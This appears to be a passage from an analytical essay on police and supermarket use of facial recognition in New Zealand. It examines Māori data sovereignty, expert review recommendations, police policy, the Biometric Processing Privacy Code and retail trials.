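A custody photograph fits these principles badly because Police don't need the suspect's consent to take it and may use it to establish blame. Morris concedes that it is unclear when law enforcement may override Indigenous data rights. The principles are easier to apply to what happens afterwards, such as who may search the photograph, how long Police keep it, and whether they may use it for a purpose they didn't state when they took it.

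In October 2020, Te Mana Raraunga raised a related objection to a contract unrelated to policing. Two years earlier, the Department of Internal Affairs had signed a ten-year agreement for face matching with a local subsidiary of DXC Technology, an American company. The system compares passport photographs to catch people with more than one identity, and other agencies can join. The network saw "clear and significant risks" to Māori data sovereignty in letting an overseas company process biometric data on that scale. In the statement as both teams quote it, the network identifies no misuse or error. Its objection is about control of the data, so a more accurate algorithm would not resolve it. The same objection could apply to the police image system, which also has an American supplier.

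Both teams also reported the view that a facial image represents individual and collective whakapapa. They attributed it to "commentators" but cited a single RNZ article, in which Taiuru was the expert quoted. On this view, a face comes from a person's ancestors and is shared in part with living relatives, so one person's consent may not settle what happens to the image. This applies more strongly to moko, because they carry ancestry in their design. The police system was also due to record and search scars, marks and tattoos, with an estimated 30,000 new records a year. That category would presumably include moko unless Police excluded them.

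Lynch and Chen learned from Taiuru that a number of cultures consider it wrong to mix images of the dead with images of the living. When someone died, the police biometrics team received a notice and marked the person's profile as deceased, but didn't delete it. This is one of the few cultural objections with a fairly simple technical remedy, since police could use the same notice to move or remove the photograph.

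Te Tiriti guarantees Māori authority over their *taonga* (treasures), so how far it protects facial data depends largely on whether that data is a taonga. In 2021 the Waitangi Tribunal accepted that Māori data could be a taonga as part of Māori knowledge, but did not conclude that all of it is. On that approach, a photograph of a moko is more likely to count as a taonga than an ordinary police mugshot.

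### The critique of digital colonialism

Writing in *Policy Quarterly*, Morris, an analyst at the Waitangi Tribunal, goes further than the two reports. Lynch and her co-authors name colonialism as one cause of the arrest and imprisonment figures, then sort uses of FRT by risk and look for safeguards. Morris argues that collecting data about Indigenous people has long been a way of controlling them, that mass surveillance continues this control, and that treating bias as a technical fault lets designers, politicians and police avoid responsibility. Morris therefore considers fairer algorithms insufficient and does not accept voluntary charters as a substitute for legislation. Morris wants policymakers to take apart colonial data management and redesign it "from the ground up".

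The practical proposals are more moderate. Agencies would work with Māori to decide whether a dataset is a taonga. The more sensitive the data, the more control Māori would have, ranging from being consulted about moderately sensitive data to having an equal say in decisions about the most sensitive. New Zealand would also store the data within the country. Morris does not call for a permanent ban on FRT, and thinks both police and the public could benefit from it under the right rules.

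The diagnosis explains why many Māori would distrust even an accurate and well-audited system, which the risk ratings miss. The remedies are less convincing for police data. Storing photographs in Wellington instead of overseas would strengthen New Zealand's legal control over them but would not change whose photographs they are. Morris also cites Lynch and Chen when listing lower accuracy among the dangers of offshore storage, but Lynch and Chen were concerned about algorithms trained on overseas faces, a problem that does not depend on where the files are kept. It is also unclear who would exercise an equal say over criminal records. It might be a tribe, a national body or the person in the photograph, and they may not agree.

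Still, Morris rightly points out that the 2022 police framework for new technology doesn't explain how Police would meet their commitment to treat data as taonga and maintain Māori sovereignty over it.

### Pacific communities

The reports contain very little on Pacific people. Lynch and Chen mention them when discussing accuracy, but the passages on discrimination in both reports give figures only for Māori at each stage of the justice system, with none for Pacific communities. The cultural discussion is also almost entirely about Māori.

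According to the joint inquiry, 10 per cent of intelligence photographs were of Pacific people, who made up about 8 per cent of the population at the 2018 census. On this measure they were only somewhat over-represented, and far less so than Māori. The figure does not cover their share of the offender database or of any future watchlist.

Pacific people who believe that police use of FRT discriminates against them can complain under the Human Rights Act 1993, first to the Human Rights Commission and then to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. Lynch and colleagues considered this route "a relatively weak form of protection".

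## What the reports recommended on deployment and what followed

The 2020 report ended with fifteen recommendations to the government and Police. Lynch and colleagues placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to use FRT, especially live FRT. Their "strong view" was that Police needed a formal moratorium on live use. Police had already said they had no plans for it, but Lynch and colleagues pointed out that this position depended on the current leadership and that no law would stop later leaders from changing it.

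Several of the other recommendations bear directly on Māori:

- The government should consult on and consider a statute governing how Police collect, keep and compare biometrics.
- Police should review which facial images they keep and for how long, and publish the ethnicity of the people in them, as they do for DNA.
- Officers should need reasonable suspicion, or something similar, before they run a facial comparison.
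- A body with independent and Māori members should oversee the image database. Above it, a biometrics commissioner could also watch over Māori data sovereignty and the Treaty partnership.
- The Privacy Commissioner should issue a binding code for biometric information.

The suspicion threshold would limit whom Police can search for, but they would still search the same photographs. The photograph of a Māori man with an old conviction would still be compared with every suspect's. Of these proposals, only the review of what Police keep could make the database less skewed.

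The report also recommended that, after a moratorium, the state use FRT in public places only to address serious crime or significant risks to public safety, at specific locations, on reasonable suspicion and with independent authorisation.

### Four levels of risk

Lynch and Chen organised their 2021 advice around a scale of risk because they found that people tend to think of live surveillance when someone mentions facial recognition.

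| Level | Example | Features that place it there |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | An officer unlocks a work phone with their face | Consent, an alternative, and little at stake |
| Medium | Trained staff search lawfully obtained CCTV footage for a known face | A person makes the final decision, with time to check |
| High | Police send an officer to stop someone after a live alert | A quick decision, based on images from a public place |
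| Unacceptable for now | Police profile individuals by their mood | Intrusive profiling with unreliable technology |

The high-risk list includes systems with "low or uncertain accuracy, especially for subsets of the population", and activities that may affect Māori and Māori data sovereignty. As of 2021, nobody had published a test on Māori faces, so the accuracy criterion would have covered almost any system that Police used to identify people.

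But the authors listed features, not whole systems, and gave no rule for a system with features from several levels. Live FRT is generally high risk, but "isolated" use at one place and time is medium risk if Police can switch the system off and it deletes data straight afterwards.

The scale also explains why they rejected a blanket ban, which would cover phone unlocking and visitor sign-in as well as crowd scanning. They added that Police have a duty to consider technology that could prevent crime, and that software that picks out the relevant clips can spare bystanders from having officers watch hours of footage of them. These are good reasons not to ban all FRT, but they don't count against a ban on live use alone. The report told Police to consider ruling out live use permanently if they could not meet the conditions for it.

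### The seven conditions

Lynch and Chen recommended that Police formally pause any consideration of live FRT and say so publicly. They had found no strong evidence that it was effective or worth its cost, and expected a backlash that could damage support for ordinary CCTV. Police should not move towards deployment until at least seven conditions were met:

1. The purpose is clear and strictly necessary.
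2. Police have consulted the community, particularly the people most likely to be affected.
3. They have considered less intrusive alternatives.
4. They have considered and mitigated the effects on Māori, children and young people.
5. They can assure accuracy, particularly with regard to bias and discrimination.
6. Oversight and governance are assured.
7. Victims of misuse or error have a way to appeal and get redress.

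The authors warned that these conditions "may never all be met" at the same time. They did not say what error rate would be low enough, or how small the gap between Māori and other people would have to be, and left Police to work out "how accurate is accurate enough". The conditions also don't require anyone independent to judge whether they have been met. The second condition requires consultation but not consent.

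Three further recommendations applied to FRT generally: police should report the ethnicity of the people whose images they hold, invest in research alongside Māori on the technology's weaknesses, and keep consulting Māori scholars and community representatives. The research would have to come early to be useful, because the fifth condition depends on local accuracy figures that did not exist.

### A low rating for a skewed database

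Lynch and Chen rated the planned police matching system low risk, although they expected Māori to be over-represented in its records. In the same report, they recommended treating disproportionate effects on Māori as a high risk in any use of FRT and listed one-to-many identification as a high-risk feature.

They reasoned that the system would speed up a search that staff could already do by hand. It would use a limited set of formally collected images. Only the central biometrics office could search it, and its examiners would train for three years. Police would treat a match as an intelligence lead and check it against other evidence, such as fingerprints. The authors also agreed with Taylor Fry, a consultancy that had reviewed police algorithms and given the system the same rating.

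These safeguards reduce the chance that one wrong match leads to a wrongful arrest. They do much less to stop wrong matches from falling disproportionately on Māori, which can happen even when each search is low risk. Police expected facial searches to add about 15,000 records a year. If each record were one search that returned twenty different people, candidate lists would contain 300,000 entries, and at least 285,000 would be for someone other than the person in the photograph. If 42 per cent of the candidates were Māori, matching their share of convictions, Māori would account for about 120,000 of those wrong entries. Most would go no further than an examiner's screen, and the true share would depend on whom Police were looking for.

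The rating also assumed safeguards and business rules "to a high standard", but Police had not finished writing the rules. Lynch and Chen said the risk could rise if Police merged databases or gave frontline officers access, and that a low rating did not justify lighter oversight. The rating is best read as a judgement about a carefully run version of the system, not a finding that the system would be fair to Māori.

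### The police response

New Zealand Police published the review on 9 December 2021 and accepted all ten recommendations. In *Police release findings from independent expert review of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), they promised not to deploy live FRT and to consult the public before changing that position. They also undertook to "consult, collaborate, and codesign" with Māori academics and community representatives, which goes beyond the consultation the review had recommended. They were more cautious about research, saying only that they would "consider" it. Their summary of the plan doesn't mention ethnicity reporting.

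Amnesty International, which was campaigning worldwide against the use of FRT for mass surveillance, welcomed the recommendation on Te Tiriti. In *People have a right to privacy and freedom of assembly*, Amnesty's New Zealand campaigns director, Lisa Woods, warned of a significant risk that the technology would worsen systemic racism. She wanted Police to decide the next steps in partnership with Māori, and called for robust systems of scrutiny.

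Police did not issue their first policy on FRT until August 2024. New Zealand Police's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)* (2024) concludes that the risks of live use in New Zealand outweigh the potential benefits. It counts a search as live unless there is a significant delay after the camera captures the image, so officers cannot avoid the rule on live use by waiting a few seconds. Police also may not use the live FRT in other people's camera systems. Lynch and Chen had recommended both this definition and this ban.

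The one exception is that a superintendent or more senior officer may authorise a single live use in "rare and extreme circumstances" with an immediate risk to life. This probably meets the condition of a clear and necessary purpose, but it does not meet those on accuracy, effects on Māori or redress, which Police could hardly settle during an emergency.

The policy is more permissive for recorded images. When Police first add an arrest photograph to a person's record, software automatically compares it with the images they already hold, and staff check any possible match. Photographs from new firearms licence applicants go through the same process. Police therefore use the technology more widely than in the searches on formal request that Lynch and Chen described in 2021, although the purpose of the automatic comparisons is to catch fraudulent and duplicate identities.

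The policy requires "sufficiently high accuracy" and no "unacceptable level of bias", but defines neither. It doesn't limit searches to serious crimes. Each unit reports its use once a year to an internal police committee, and systems need an audit log only "where possible".

RNZ's *NZ Police finally has facial recognition policy* (2024) reported that the policy does not mention Māori or Te Tiriti. Police replied that they had sought input from their internal Māori, Pacific and Ethnic Services group and from Māori members of their expert panel, and had shared the draft with an independent panel studying bias in policing. This consultation was largely with people already advising Police, and the policy's text contains no duty to Māori. RNZ also reported that Police still held thousands of unlawfully gathered images, mostly of young Māori, and were looking for a way to delete them as the Privacy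 Commissioner had ordered.

RNZ found New Zealand's policy stricter than the European Union's AI Act on live use but looser on delayed searches. The Act allows live use for some serious crimes and would often require a judge or another outsider to approve a delayed search.

### Pressure for wider powers

People who stress crime prevention have a reasonable case for facial recognition, particularly when it is used on recorded material. Police use it to search large collections of child abuse images for victims they might still be able to rescue, and few critics would want officers to do this manually.

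Since 2025, the argument has been more about which photographs Police may take and keep. That year the Supreme Court found that Police had unlawfully used a photograph from a routine traffic stop to secure an unrelated conviction. RNZ's *Government promises to give police more information-collecting powers, details scant* (2025) reported that Police Minister Mark Mitchell wanted a law change to make the country safer. The police union said officers desperately needed clearer rules, especially when they could be using tools such as FRT more.

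Maguire (2026) reports in *New Zealand seeks new police powers after landmark privacy ruling* that the resulting bill would clarify that Police can collect and use images for lawful purposes, including intelligence and crime prevention. Critics warned that it would significantly weaken privacy. The version the Justice Committee sent back to the House, New Zealand Parliament's *Policing Amendment Bill* (2026), would take effect six months after Royal assent.

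The 2020 report had recommended legislation, mainly to limit how images are collected and compared. A broader power to keep intelligence photographs could instead enlarge the pool from which Police might one day draw a watchlist, even without a decision on live FRT. This would probably affect Māori more than others, because they are already over-represented in those photographs.

Police had not adopted live facial recognition by 2026. In *Live facial recognition*, the New Zealand Police Association noted that police in Western Australia had begun scanning faces in public, and that the question for New Zealand was "no longer purely hypothetical". Another of the union's articles, *Our place in the face race*, describes an American expert's surprise at New Zealand's caution. American agencies tend to use whatever the law does not forbid, while New Zealand Police can spend months or years making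 sure a practice will survive a legal challenge.

Pennington (2026), in *Police say they're assessing how to use emerging technology*, reported that official documents showed Police had broken their own safeguards several times in 2024 and 2025 when they used generative AI in investigations. The documents did not concern FRT, and the tools did speed up the translation of messages. But Police control facial recognition in much the same way, through rules that they write and audit themselves, and these rules protect the public only if staff follow them.

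### Facial recognition in shops

Police held back from live FRT, but Foodstuffs North Island, which runs the island's New World and Pak'nSave supermarkets, tested it in 25 stores from February to September 2024. Cameras compared each shopper with that store's watchlist of people who had behaved in seriously harmful ways, such as by assaulting staff. Two trained employees had to agree on a match before anyone acted on it.

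As the trial began, Deputy Police Commissioner Tania Kura called for an open discussion of its benefits, privacy problems and bias, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand grocery stores adding facial recognition, police want open discussion*.

The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, reported on his inquiry in June 2025. The cameras had made about 226 million scans, many of the same people, and the system had deleted almost all the images within a minute. It raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208 as matches. The inquiry recorded nine misidentifications. An evaluation estimated that the system had reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16 per cent. Webster concluded that the trial complied with the Privacy Act, largely because of its safeguards.

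The nine errors amount to about one in every 190 alerts. Alerts are a better basis for the error rate than the 226 million scans, since staff could only misidentify someone after an alert. The true rate may be higher, because a shopper who is wrongly watched or turned away may not complain.

In one case, in April 2024, staff at a New World in Rotorua mistook a Māori woman for someone banned from the store. Foodstuffs blamed human error. A single case can't establish bias, and nine errors would be too few to measure it, even with an ethnic breakdown. The 534 alerts that staff did not confirm would be more informative if someone could establish which were false and who was flagged. Webster remained concerned about possible bias against Māori and Pacific people, and about software not trained on New Zealanders.

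Lynch and Chen wrote their seven conditions for Police, who can arrest people, whereas a shop can only exclude them. Exclusion from the local supermarket is still serious in a small town. The Foodstuffs trial did well against the conditions on purpose and oversight, because its watchlist was narrow and an independent regulator examined the trial. The estimated fall in harmful behaviour is also better evidence of a benefit than Lynch and Chen had found for police use of live facial recognition. The trial did not meet the condition on accuracy, because nobody had shown that the system worked equally well for Māori. For the same reason, Foodstuffs could not show that it had mitigated the effects on them.

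The Biometric Processing Privacy Code, which Webster issued in 2025, turned several of the conditions into law. It took effect for new systems in November 2025, and organisations already using biometrics had until August 2026 to comply. An organisation must have a lawful purpose for which biometric processing is necessary, check that no less intrusive method would work, and adopt safeguards. The processing must also be proportionate to the privacy risk, and the organisation must consider cultural impacts and effects on Māori when judging this.

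This code is close to the one Lynch and colleagues had proposed five years earlier. It covers public agencies as well as businesses, with exceptions for law enforcement. It satisfies the fourth condition only in part. An organisation has to weigh the effects on Māori, but it makes the initial judgement itself and may decide that the benefits outweigh them. The code doesn't set a maximum error rate for any ethnic group or give Māori a veto.

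The code was already in force when Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, began its New Zealand rollout in 2026. Bunnings therefore had to consider alternatives and effects on Māori before it switched on the cameras. Foodstuffs had no such specific duty in 2024. The code also gives Bunnings firmer rules on purpose, oversight and complaints. But Bunnings, like Foodstuffs, faces a lack of accuracy tests on Māori faces, which a careful assessment cannot make up for.

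In December 2026 Woolworths started a trial at two Auckland supermarkets, Takanini and Mount Roskill. News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026) reported the company's reason, a 360 per cent rise over four years in incidents involving weapons such as knives and machetes. Protecting staff is a serious purpose, but it is less clear that FRT is necessary for it, because the software can only recognise people already on a watchlist. It would not detect a weapon or a first-time attacker. The case for using it therefore depends on how many incidents involve known offenders. Takanini is in south Auckland, home to large Māori and Pacific communities, so the trial should examine errors affecting these communities from the start.

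Lynch and Chen warned in 2021 that Police could get around their own pause on live FRT by relying on other people's cameras, and advised them to refuse offers of live matches from private companies while the pause lasted. The 2024 policy stops Police from using a shop's live FRT themselves. But if a shop's system raises an alert and staff call the emergency number, officers may still end up responding to a live match.

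### Lynch's later writing

Lynch has continued to reject a blanket ban in favour of regulation, both in a 2022 essay, *Beyond the Ban*, and in *Principled Regulation of Facial Recognition Technology*, a Cambridge handbook chapter written with Liz Campbell, one of her 2020 co-authors. Lynch and Campbell argue that the law can prohibit or restrict unacceptable uses while allowing less hazardous ones.

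Lynch became more insistent on legislation. In 2020 she and her co-authors asked the government to consider a statute. The 2021 report, which Police commissioned, concentrated on what Police could do themselves. In the chapter, Lynch and Campbell want public bodies to use FRT only with "explicit statutory authorisation" and after ethical review. They also want independent approval of operations and a strong regulator modelled on Scotland's Biometrics Commissioner. Read literally, their proposals would apply even to the identity matching that Lynch had rated as low risk in 2021.

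One reason for the chapter's firmer line is that Lynch and Campbell suspect public opinion probably matters as much as principle when police forces restrain themselves. In research from May 2024 that RNZ quoted, Lynch praised many of the existing guidelines and reviewers but warned of the "ever-present risk" that internal policy would change with new leaders or attitudes. The 2020 report had made the same objection to the police promise not to use live FRT.

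The chapter adds little about Māori. It mentions the Treaty partnership in the Algorithm Charter and the Māori expertise on the police panel, but its closing proposals do not specify a role for Māori in authorising or overseeing FRT. It also does not cover private companies, so it does not show whether Lynch would apply the same standard to supermarkets.
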